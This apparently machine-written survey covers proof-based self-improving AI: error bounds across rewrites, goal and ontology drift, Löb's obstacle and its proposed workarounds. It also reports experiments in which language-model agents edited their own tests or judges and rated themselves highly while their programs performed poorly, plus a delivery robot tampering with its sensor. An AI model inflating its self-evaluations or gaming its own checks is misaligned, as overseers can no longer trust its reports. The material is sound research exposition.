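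This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound, because ε is the error in a version's value, not in an axiom. If a round is worth one point per unit of charge used, and a stranded robot is worth nothing, the standard values the three versions at 90, 95 and 98, but their true values are 90, 95 and 0. An axiom that is wrong by 3% has produced an error of 98 points in the standard's value for the third version. Designers therefore can't assume that ε is small just because they know each of their axioms is nearly right.

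Version 3 ended up in the gap between 97 and 100 because longer rounds score higher, and a search for improvements therefore moves towards whatever limit the axioms set. If the axioms set that limit too high, the search will tend to go past the real one.

The same thing happens in ordinary engineering calculations. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) reports a test on 90 problems from a standard library of linear programs, which are problems of finding the best plan under a list of constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed the optimal plan for each problem, then randomly changed the less certain numbers in the constraints by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan then broke some constraint by more than 50% of its required level. For one constraint in a problem with 1,000 variables, the worst such change produced a violation of 450%.

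Their other example is an antenna made of 40 rings, designed to receive signals from one range of directions and suppress the rest. With the rings set exactly as designed, the unwanted response was at most 0.018, on a scale where the wanted response was close to 1. When the settings were off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536. Both examples are single optimisations, but each step in a chain of self-modifications faces the same problem if it searches for the highest provable score.

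Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recommend planning for every value in a stated range instead of one best estimate. An antenna designed this way had an unwanted response of about 0.065, with or without errors of 0.1%. For the linear programs, protection against small errors made the solutions almost no worse. If the robot's axioms had given only a range of 95 to 100 units for the battery, it would have been impossible to prove that version 3 would get home, and the chain would have stopped at version 2. But the range has to contain the real value. With a range of 98 to 100, the chain would still have continued to version 3.

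### Where a proof-based system fits

Tětek and colleagues' theorems are about optimisers, not proof searchers, so applying their categories to a Gödel machine is an inference. A false axiom in such a machine looks most like an error of knowledge. Wrong reward or utility axioms correspond to an error of utility, and wrong hardware or environment axioms to an error of belief. If every version inherits these axioms unchanged, the limits on the resulting loss should not grow along the chain. The battery error is a large error of belief, because under the axioms the robot has a 100% chance of getting home on a 98-unit round, while its true chance is zero.

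But the limits on errors of knowledge assume perfect optimisation. A Gödel machine may start with a poor policy and misses improvements it can't prove, so it also has an error of choice, which may be large from the beginning.

Whether that error can grow depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's usual sum of rewards gives every step equal weight, so an accepted rewrite can't gain a little now by giving up much more later, at least according to the axioms. If the designers added a discount factor γ, it could. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the present software would earn 0.5 per step forever, with nothing better for the proof searcher to find. A rewrite that earns 0.51 for 917 steps and nothing afterwards is worth about 51, compared with 50 for the present software, so the machine could prove the target theorem and switch. A later version might prove that another rewrite would avoid the collapse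 in reward, but only if the first rewrite had left a proof searcher in place.

The 2ε bound covers any chain of proved rewrites in which the standard stays fixed, the score never falls and ε is known, even if the optimisation is poor. Proofs from the axioms can establish that the score doesn't fall, but they can't establish ε, because that requires comparing the axioms with the world. The robot, for example, can prove from its own axioms that the 98-unit round is safe.

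## What happens when versions rewrite their assumptions?

A gauge reading could show that the robot's battery holds 97 units, not the 100 its axiom states, but the reading helps only if some version is allowed to rewrite that axiom. If versions can rewrite their axioms, however, the limit of 2ε on the total loss may no longer hold. It held for any number of rounds because every version judged by the same standard, and a version that rewrites its axioms may give its successor a different one.

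### How losses add up

Suppose version *i* scores itself and its proposed successor by its own standard, *S*ᵢ, which is within εᵢ of the true value for both. It accepts the successor if the score doesn't fall. Then

*V*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ *S*ᵢ(*i*+1) − εᵢ ≥ *S*ᵢ(*i*) − εᵢ ≥ *V*ᵢ − 2εᵢ

One round can therefore lose up to 2εᵢ, and a chain can lose up to the sum of these amounts.

When each version replaces the standard used to judge its successor, small errors can add up. Suppose version 0 is worth 0.80 but scores 0.79 under its standard. Version 1 is worth 0.78 but also scores 0.79, so it passes. If the standard stayed fixed, version 2 would have to match that inflated 0.79, and the losses would not add up. But under a new standard, version 1 may score only 0.77, so a version 2 worth 0.76 passes if it also scores 0.77. If this pattern continues, the value falls to 0.60 after ten rounds, though no standard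 was ever wrong by more than 0.01.

| The standard's error | Largest total loss after *n* rounds | On a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard throughout, within ε | 2ε | 0.02 for ε = 0.01 |
| A new standard each round, always within ε | 2*n*ε | ε = 0.01 can use up the scale in 50 rounds |
| Zero at first, then growing by δ a round | δ*n*(*n* − 1) | δ = 0.001 can use up the scale in about 33 rounds |
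| ε at first, then halving each round | Less than 4ε | Less than 0.04 for ε = 0.01 |

In the third case the errors are 0, δ, 2δ and so on. They add up to δ*n*(*n* − 1)/2, and each counts twice. In the last case the errors add up to less than 2ε. When the standards change, the true value can fall at every step, as in the chain of Moser and colleagues, even if every standard is nearly right.

These are worst cases, in which every error favours the wrong candidate. Random errors would do less harm, but they wouldn't cancel out, because a search for high scores tends to find the candidates that the current standard overrates.

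Even if self-correction holds the error at 0.02, a long chain can lose 0.04 in every round. Requiring each successor to score higher by a wide enough margin prevents these losses. If every standard is within 0.01 of the true value and a successor must score at least 0.03 higher, each accepted change really gains at least 0.01. But the designers have to know that the standards are that accurate.

All this assumes that each version evaluates only its immediate successor. Schmidhuber's target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so the machine would rewrite its axioms only after proving that the eventual results are better by the standard of the old axioms. That original standard, including any mistakes in it, then applies to the whole chain.

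### The point of comparison

Suppose the axioms put a motor's top speed at 10 km/h, and a rule lets each version change the figure by at most 1%. If that means 1% of the previous version's figure, the figure can double in 70 changes, since 1.01⁷⁰ is slightly more than 2. If every version must instead stay within 1% of the original figure, the figure can never leave the range from 9.9 to 10.1 km/h.

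A similar change of reference helps with acceptance standards. Each version also requires its successor to score at least as well as version 0 by the current standard. The inequality above, with version 0 in place of version *i*, then limits the total loss to 2εᵢ. This bound depends only on the latest standard's error, even if the standard changes every round. If the error grows by 0.001 a round, the possible loss after 33 rounds is 0.064 instead of the whole scale. However, the rule doesn't protect gains made since version 0.

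But the original figure may be wrong. If the motor really reaches 12 km/h, a rule that keeps the figure within 1% of 10 km/h prevents the correction as well as the drift.

### A goal with the same wording

Designers might let the world model change and leave the goal alone. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw two difficulties with this.

Suppose a robot's goal is to deliver a parcel, and each version accepts a successor once it has proved that every action the successor takes will achieve that goal. A successor that acts only on a proof that the action will deliver the parcel passes this test. A successor that also requires a proof that the robot will first turn in a circle passes too, because any action that meets both requirements meets the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such additions "barnacles". Successors can keep adding them and still pass, until hardly any action qualifies. A rule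 that requires proof of *improvement* is stricter, since turning in circles wastes time and a good utility function penalizes that. But it still allows any barnacle that doesn't lower utility according to the axioms.

Freezing the goal's text also achieves little unless its interpretation is frozen too. A robot's goal might read "maximise the number of parcels delivered", where "delivered" is defined by code that turns camera images into a list of events. If a later version replaces this code with something faster that also counts parcels left at the wrong door as delivered, the robot pursues a different goal even though the text hasn't changed. To prevent that, designers would have to freeze the image code and everything it depends on, which could be most of the system.

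A version could instead judge the new code by its own current interpretation, as the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues would. It would then reject the faster code if it could foresee the misdelivered parcels. This works as long as the old concepts still apply to the world as the new version describes it.

### When the old concepts disappear

An agent's goal is written in terms of its ontology, which is its model of what exists and how it behaves. When the agent replaces that ontology, it faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve,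 but its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model.

Designers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that is only a proxy for it. The delivery robot does this when it taps its own sensor.

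He proposes translating the goal instead. A map assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the old model's states, and the value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities. A program searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with which each model best predicts the other's behaviour and sensor readings.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five locations. The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. As hoped, the right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other location had a value of 0.

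That goal was easy to translate because the sensors identify the ends. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand at the second location from the left. De Blanc's map still gives that location a value of 1, but it now gives the middle one 0.50. Translating the result back with his reverse map gives the old second location 0.85 and the third, which started at 0, 0.14. After five such round trips the values are 0.57 and 0.40, and after ten they are 0.47 and 0.45, so the agent has almost lost its preference for the second location. No real chain would alternate between the same two models, but a series of slightly blurred translations could have the same effect. Translating the original utility function directly into the newest model would blur it only once, if a good map between two such distant models exists.

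De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, his program got stuck on several different answers, and he reported the best from ten runs. A close match between two models' predictions also does not show that the translated goal is what the designers would want.

### Agents that write their own tests

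Experiments from 2026 let systems revise the tests or judges that guide their changes, though none of these systems proves its changes. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both its program and the tests it used to judge the program. A hidden evaluation measured how well the program really played, using changes to the game such as randomly repeated moves.

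In all 35 combinations of model and game, the model's final score for itself was at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 in every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored 0 points and random play scores about 68. Some models never found a useful program, and others found one but later overwrote it while their tests kept passing.

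Rules about the tests didn't solve the problem. In the game Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried allowing only edits that made the tests stricter, which doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Separately, they required each program to beat a trivial baseline. For four of the six models in this comparison, each rule led to worse play than having no rule.

Their remedy compares each candidate with the current program on hidden games and tells the model only whether the candidate passed. If the candidate did clearly worse, the old program and the old tests are restored. With Gemini-3-Flash, this raised the final Breakout score from 7.9 to 30.0. Part of the benefit came from restoring the old state. When four models had equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests but restored the last accepted state after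 a failure, and 15.4 with the hidden comparison. The hidden comparison could also be wrong. In one run, it approved a change that raised the score on the hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2, but the final evaluation score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

A judge can also change without anyone editing it. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained small code-writing models on their own output for five rounds. In one condition, the model wrote 20,000 programs each round, scored them itself and trained on the quarter it scored highest, so each round also changed the judge. In the clearest case, the scores the model gave its own code rose while the code got worse.

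Song and colleagues prove that if a judge gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, training on the accepted programs is the same as training on all of them. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, come close to this. In the fifth round, 32.0% of the programs it selected passed an execution check, compared with 33.4% when it trained on everything. Using a fixed outside rule that accepted only code that compiled raised the figure to 89.8%.

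That rule didn't stop the model from getting worse either. Its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 37.2% to 9.8% with the compilation rule, 12.2% with its own scores and 4.3% with no filter. On a second set, the compilation rule did best. A check that never changes can reject code that doesn't compile in every round and still accept code that compiles but gives wrong answers.

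### Evaluators that got better

Revising the evaluator has helped when each new version was checked against a fixed standard. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents edit their own code, and the AI reviewers that grade their work evolve alongside them. The search runs in epochs, and the reviewer stays the same within each one. At the end of an epoch, a challenger replaces the reviewer only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code patches that people accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, since scores from different reviewers don't measure the same thing.

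If the system estimates each reviewer's accuracy on the fixed examples to within η, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most 2η. If the system keeps one estimate for each reviewer, the argument that applies to a fixed standard limits the total drop to 2η over any number of replacements. If it makes new estimates each time, the limit after n replacements is 2nη, as for any series of new standards.

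The resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks in DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, while an agent from a search with a fixed evaluation solved 75.0%. The new system had an additional reviewer as well as a changing one, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The new system had no advantage in writing mathematical proofs for the same search cost.

The clearest correction of an evaluator came in a test on scientific papers. The fixed-evaluation search had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded candidate replacements for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions, though the lenient reviewer was more accurate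 overall. The 2η limit doesn't cover this step, because the researchers decided what counted as an error and changed the criterion for choosing a reviewer to match.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan et al., 2026) compares an evolving set of criteria with a frozen one. The criteria are a list of behavioural weaknesses, which the agent draws from its own failures and uses to decide which of its instructions, tools and other supporting code to change. It adopts a change only if its score on separate validation tasks rises by more than 5 percentage points, so the acceptance standard stays fixed while the list evolves.

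| Agent | Average success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Before any changes | 44.2% |
| Changes guided by the first list, never updated | 44.4% |
| Changes made without a list | 45.8% |
| Changes guided by an evolving list | 53.7% |

The agent did worse with the frozen list than with no list. Chen and colleagues suggest that the frozen list kept directing effort at problems the agent had already solved. The updated lists also show how a standard can move a long way in small steps. In the later rounds, each list was very similar to the one before but had little in common with the first. This drift was harmless here because the list was not used to decide which changes the agent kept. If it had been, comparing each list with the one before would not have revealed how far the standard had moved.

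These studies used different tasks and models, so the comparisons within each study are better evidence than any contrast between them.

### A better system or a kinder judge

When the evaluator and the system both change, a higher score is ambiguous. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving old versions and rescoring them with each version of the evaluator under identical conditions. Suppose version 4 scored 0.70 with the old evaluator and version 5 scores 0.80 with the new one. Rescoring might give:

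| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Version 5 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Both evaluators score version 5 below version 4, so the apparent gain of 0.10 came entirely from one evaluator's more lenient scoring. If they had ranked the versions differently, rescoring alone couldn't have shown which evaluator to trust. Pu and colleagues note that the revised criteria need their own validation.

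### When revision reduces error

Axioms that can't be changed keep any errors they started with. Letting versions revise their axioms can remove those errors or introduce new ones, depending largely on the source of the information used to revise them.

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on any judge that relies only on what the agent can see. Let *D* be the largest difference between a visible event's probability under good changes and its probability under bad ones. Then the rates at which the judge accepts bad changes and rejects good ones add up to at least 1 − *D*. If *D* is 0.2, at least one of the two rates must be 0.4 or more, however the agent revises its tests. A revision can do better only if it uses evidence that depends on whether the assumption is true, such as readings from a charge gauge for the battery or a stopwatch for the motor.

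Such evidence reduces error slowly, because the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent readings. Halving the error takes four times as many readings. Halving it in every round, as in the table's last case, would take about a million times as many readings by the tenth revision as at the start. If each round adds the same number of readings instead, the error in round *i* is about ε/√*i*. With ε = 0.01, the possible losses add up to the whole scale after roughly 660 rounds instead of 50, so a long chain still has no guarantee. The comparison with version 0 gives a better guarantee here, because the possible loss shrinks along with the current error.

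An AI judge can also replace an outside reviewer if its decisions stay close enough to the reviewer's. Suppose that their probabilities of accepting any given program differ by at most ε, and that the reviewer accepts at least a share *z* of what the model writes. Song and colleagues show that the probabilities of programs in the two resulting sets of training data then differ by at most 2ε/*z*, summed over all programs. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.04 if the reviewer accepts half of the programs, but 0.4 if it accepts only 5%. The judge therefore has to be most accurate when good work is rare, and someone has to keep checking it against the reviewer as the model and the judge change.

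Errors in the goal are harder to correct than errors in the world model. An agent can correct its assumption about the motor's top speed with a stopwatch, but only people can tell it whether the designers wanted parcels left at the right door. A "realistic" agent would resist their correction.

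## Can a version trust successors that use its own logic?

A chain of proved self-modifications can stall even if every rule of inference is valid and every axiom is true, so that the robot's battery figure is right and "delivered" means what its designers intended. To approve a successor that will prove things and act on them by itself, a version needs reason to believe that whatever the successor proves will be true. If both use the same logic, the version cannot prove this, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

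A version that can't justify a rewrite keeps its present code, so the problem directly causes missed improvements rather than errors. But some workarounds put false statements into the chain.

### Approving proofs that don't exist yet

If a version could predict everything its successor would do, it wouldn't have to rely on the successor's proofs. But a successor that predictable is hardly cleverer than its predecessor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want a version to approve its successor by general reasoning about how the successor chooses, without knowing which choices it will make. They call this the Vingean principle.

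Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out what that reasoning looks like. Their agent has a default action for every observation and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. A suggestion must come with a proof, in some logic *T*, that it is worth at least as much as the default. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default. Suppose this agent considers turning itself into a successor of the same design. It needs to show that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own default:

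1. Whatever the successor observes, it will take either the default or an action that *T* proves to be at least as good.
2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If *T* proves that the action is at least as good, the action really is at least as good.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the successor's source code. Step 3 is the claim that *T* is sound, at least for statements of this kind. The designers also rely on this claim when they switch on version 0, but they can believe it without a proof. The agent has to prove it within *T*, because it may act only on proofs.

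A version that stays in charge can also check its assistant's proofs itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own logic. When the assistant reports a theorem, the machine can't act on the report alone, but it can fetch the proof and check every line, even though the result of the check is a foregone conclusion. A version that hands over control can't do this, because it will no longer be running when its successor finds the proofs.

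### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be any logic that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

In other words, *T* can prove "if this is provable, it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses three facts about *T*. First, if *T* proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in *T*. Second, *T* proves that □(φ → ψ) and □φ together imply □ψ. Third, *T* proves □φ → □□φ. The proof also needs a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

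1. By construction, *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → φ).
2. *T* can prove that it proves this, and can combine the proofs, so it gets □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ).
3. Since □*L* → □□*L*, this shortens to □*L* → □φ.
4. Now suppose *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □*L* → φ.
5. But □*L* → φ is what *L* states, so *T* has proved *L*.
6. *T* therefore proves □*L*, and by line 4 it proves φ.

The argument works for any φ, including 0 = 1, so if *T* proved its own soundness in general, it would also prove that 0 = 1. For Fallenstein and Soares' agent, *T* would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the agent could justify any action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A version can't use this general argument to approve a successor that reasons in the same logic or a stronger one.

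The theorem holds for any reading of □ that obeys the three facts, not only mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief obey them too. Most models of agency in game theory and computer science rest on these logics, which become inconsistent once they can express sentences like *L*. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

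### A ladder that runs out

A logic can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger logic can prove it. Let *T*+1 be *T* together with axioms stating that whatever *T* proves is true. *T*+2 adds the same axioms for *T*+1, and so on. A version that uses *T*+7 can approve a successor that uses *T*+6, which can approve one that uses *T*+5. After seven rewrites, the current version uses *T* and can't approve another successor in this way.

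The designers could start at a higher level, such as *T*+1,000,000,000. If *T* is sound, then so is every level above it, so this adds no new risk. If only rewrites used up levels, it would allow a billion of them, enough for the chains Yudkowsky has in mind. But Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its code alone as one that hands over to an identical successor, so every decision that relies on later ones uses up a level. At a thousand such decisions a second, a billion levels would last less than twelve days.

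Starting at an infinite level doesn't let the chain continue forever either. Ordinals extend the counting numbers: ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, up to ω·2 and beyond. *T*+ω includes all the finite levels. A version that uses it can approve a successor at any lower level, but every level below ω is finite. If the version picks *T*+1,000,000, for example, the chain has a million rewrites left. Starting at ω·2 would let versions choose such a number twice. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, so the chain also ends, wherever it starts.

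Each successor can also prove less mathematics than the version before it. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove this for hydras of any given height. It can also prove that it has a proof for each height, but it can't prove that every hydra loses. PA+1 can, because its extra axioms let it infer "true for each height" from "provable for each height". Weaver shows that no consistent logic that includes arithmetic can always make that inference from its own proofs.

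### A button that nobody presses

Designers can't safely remove the obstacle by letting each version assume its successor's proofs are right. Fallenstein and Soares show why with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a valid argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

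This argument relies only on the agent's complete trust in its later reasoning, not on any formal logic. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses ordinary set theory from justifying waiting, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must therefore allow good rewrites but not endless postponement.

### Theories that trust the next one

Herreshoff found a way to let every version trust its successor without the logic getting weaker than some starting theory *T*. The method has to be indirect, because a simpler one fails. Take an endless series of theories *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂, and so on, each consisting of *T* and axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. Each theory trusts the next, and none directly trusts itself. But raising every index in a *T*₀ proof by one turns it into a *T*₁ proof, and *T*₀ can prove this. *T*₀ can therefore prove that *T*₁ proves everything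 *T*₀ does. Combined with its axioms that whatever *T*₁ proves is true, this lets *T*₀ prove its own soundness, so it is inconsistent.

Herreshoff's theories block this by attaching a condition to the axioms. *T*ₙ trusts *T*ₙ₊₁ only if the number *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory that is much stronger than *T*. For any particular *n*, a version can check the condition by decoding the number, and the condition will hold if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think. Each version can therefore trust the next. But raising the indices is safe only if the condition holds for all *n*, which would mean that ZF is consistent, and *T* is too weak to prove that.

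The drawback is that *T*₀ proves a false statement. It can prove that if the condition held for every *n*, then *T*₀ would trust itself and be inconsistent. It therefore concludes that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that ZF contains a contradiction. Every version in the chain inherits a theorem of this kind.

How much harm the false theorem could do depends on the goal. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic can't prove a false statement of the form "this never happens" if a program can check each case, because a counterexample would be provable. A proof that the delivery robot never leaves the road would therefore still be reliable, given a correct model of the robot and the road. But a proof that something *eventually* happens could be wrong. *T*₀ proves that a search for a contradiction in ZF will end, so it also proves that a robot which finishes this search before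 setting out will deliver its parcels, when in fact the robot would never set out. Requiring delivery by midnight would remove this particular danger, since *T*₀ can't prove that the search will end by then.

Fallenstein later found an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements, each of which trusts the next for statements of the form "for every *l*, ψ(*k*, *l*)", where a program can decide each case, such as "up to time *l*, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares show how to put a comparison of total rewards into this form. They weight the reward at step *t* by a discount factor γₜ, and the factors add up to a finite total. After any number of steps, a rewrite's rewards so far plus the most that the remaining steps could add give an upper bound on its total. The default's rewards so far give a lower bound on the default's total. The rewrite is at least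 as good as the default exactly when no upper bound for the rewrite falls below any lower bound for the default, and each comparison is a finite calculation.

An agent with these theories can approve an unlimited number of successors without inheriting a false theorem. But its environment must be computable and its goal must discount later outcomes, so a version may give up a great deal in the distant future for a small gain now.

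### Safety for an unspecified number of steps

In Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, every version uses the same theory. The theory contains an extra symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes its value. The additional axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Suppose each version may act only after proving that its action is safe for the next κ steps. At step 10, a version considers a successor that will take over at step 11. The successor will act only with a proof that its action is safe up to step 11 + κ. The axioms let the present version conclude only that the action is safe up to step 11 + (κ − 1). This equals step 10 + κ, which is as far as the present version's own proof must extend. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and so can every later version.

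Induction shows that the axioms are consistent. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition isn't met. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number *n*, then so is everything the theory proves, which makes the new axioms true when κ is *n* + 1. The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, so this theory doesn't require a false belief about arithmetic.

The versions can no longer prove that they will be safe for any definite length of time. The theory can't prove even that κ is at least 1, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0. Designers outside the theory can interpret κ as a billion in the same proof and conclude that a billion steps are safe, but no version in the chain can draw that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both this theory and Herreshoff's as demonstrations that the obstacle can be overcome, not as something a real agent should believe.

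Weaver instead adds a predicate to the logic meaning "assertible", which applies to statements that have a perfect justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it stays consistent because it gives up any axiom leading from "assertible" to "true". If a theorem permits some action, a proof that the theorem is assertible permits it too, so the machine can now act on the theorem-proving assistant's reports.

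Delegating actions is harder, because the first agent must vouch for every judgement the second will make. Weaver's solution requires agent *i* to prove only that the goal is assertible to degree κᵢ, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on forever. Any single proof uses only finitely many of these equations, which ordinary numbers can satisfy, so no proof ends in a contradiction. But ordinary numbers can't satisfy all the equations at once, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every finite number. Weaver thinks any solution to the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pose it will probably have some oddity like this.

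### Nearly exact self-knowledge

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz tried replacing proof with probability. In their system, a function *P* assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about *P*. They want *P* to describe its own probabilities correctly. No *P* can do this exactly, but they prove that some *P* meets a slightly weaker requirement. If the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then *P* assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

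The sentence "*P* gives this sentence a probability below one half" can consistently have only one probability, exactly one half. If its probability were 0.4, *P* would be certain that it is true and would have to give it a probability of 1. If it were 0.6, *P* would be certain that it is false and would have to give it 0. *P* can't be certain on which side of one half the probability lies, but it can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half.

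The margin can be as small as anyone likes, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in this system in almost the same form. The system also can't run on a real computer, so it doesn't provide a working design.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Another approach keeps the same logic but changes what a version has to prove about its successor. *Working through a small tiling result* explains this approach with programs that answer whether they would like some chocolate and whether they accept a given program as their successor. Each program should accept the chocolate, and so should every program that later replaces it.

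Under the obvious definition, a program is good if every chain of accepted successors starting from it always takes the chocolate. If *T* is sound, a program that takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the successors that *T* proves good is itself good. But *T* can't prove that this program is good, so the program would reject an exact copy of itself.

The remedy is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. To show that the program meets this definition, *T* has to prove that every successor the program accepts is provably good, and this is true by construction because the program accepts no others. The program accepts its copy and every successor that the original program would have accepted.

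The new definition gives each version a weaker guarantee. A version can prove that each later handover will come with a proof, but it can't prove that the chocolate will be taken ten handovers later. People who believe that *T* is sound can draw that conclusion about the whole chain. The method is also brittle, as noted in the post, because it rejects a successor that acts once it has proved that a proof of safety exists, although that successor would be just as safe.

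The method works for a condition that every version must meet straight away, such as taking the chocolate, but not for a task that versions may put off. Suppose a program counts as good if it presses the button now or hands over to a successor that is provably good. For a program that never presses the button and always hands over to its own copy, "if it is provably good, then it is good" is true by definition, so by Löb's theorem *T* proves that the program is good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had rejected a similar rule, under which an action was acceptable if it was safe or provably acceptable, because every action passes.

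### A separate rule for internal changes

Designers could also set a different rule for changes to the program's own code than for its other actions. Under this rule, a version may install any successor that keeps the same logic and acceptance rule, without proving that the logic is trustworthy. The designers have already decided to rely on that logic, so they lose nothing by relying on it again in the next version.

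One drawback of this rule is that no version could improve its logic. Another is that the rule has to distinguish changes an agent makes to itself from its other actions. A robot could replace its own software with a copy, but it couldn't justify installing the same software on the robot next to it, since that would be an ordinary action and would need a proof. Moving to a new computer, or spreading itself over several, could count as either. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system may eventually want to make such changes, and in their model an agent judges a new architecture by the same reasoning as any other action.

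Weaver suggests a stricter division, in which the successor serves only as a theorem-proving assistant and is not allowed to act. This removes the problem of trusting its actions. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the code that turns conclusions into actions from being rewritten.

### A bet that comes up only when it pays badly

These constructions mostly concern certainty, but real successors will have to act on probabilities. Suppose a bet on a hidden coin pays $40 for tails and $10 for heads, so it is worth $25 on average. The alternative is a certain $20. A successor takes the bet whenever its checker has a proof that the bet's expected value is higher. But its proposer can see the coin and suggests the bet only when the coin shows heads. Each proof is valid given the checker's information, but the successor gets $10 every time it takes the bet.

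Complete trust in the successor's logic wouldn't have prevented this. The version that approved the successor could have proved that every bet the successor took would have a calculated value of $25, but it couldn't have inferred that those bets would pay $25 on average, because whether the successor takes the bet depends on the coin. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary theorem, which is true whatever reason someone had for proving it.

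The correct calculation treats the suggestion itself as evidence. The bet's expected value is $10, given that the proposer suggested it. But the checker needs an accurate model of the proposer to work this out, and the two were separated so that nobody would have to understand the proposer.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this to study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility instead of requiring a proof for each action. In the paper, one agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property *tiles* if an agent with the property trusts its later selves to keep it.

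Ordinary expected-utility agents often don't trust their later selves, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, because paying would then only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore want to modify itself into an agent that pays.

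Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Demski and colleagues study two versions. With *u* for utility and all expectations taken from the agent's original beliefs, they are:

- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once: the policy π with the highest E[*u* | my policy is π].
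- UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time: on observing *o*, the action *a* with the highest E[*u* | I do *a* when I observe *o*].

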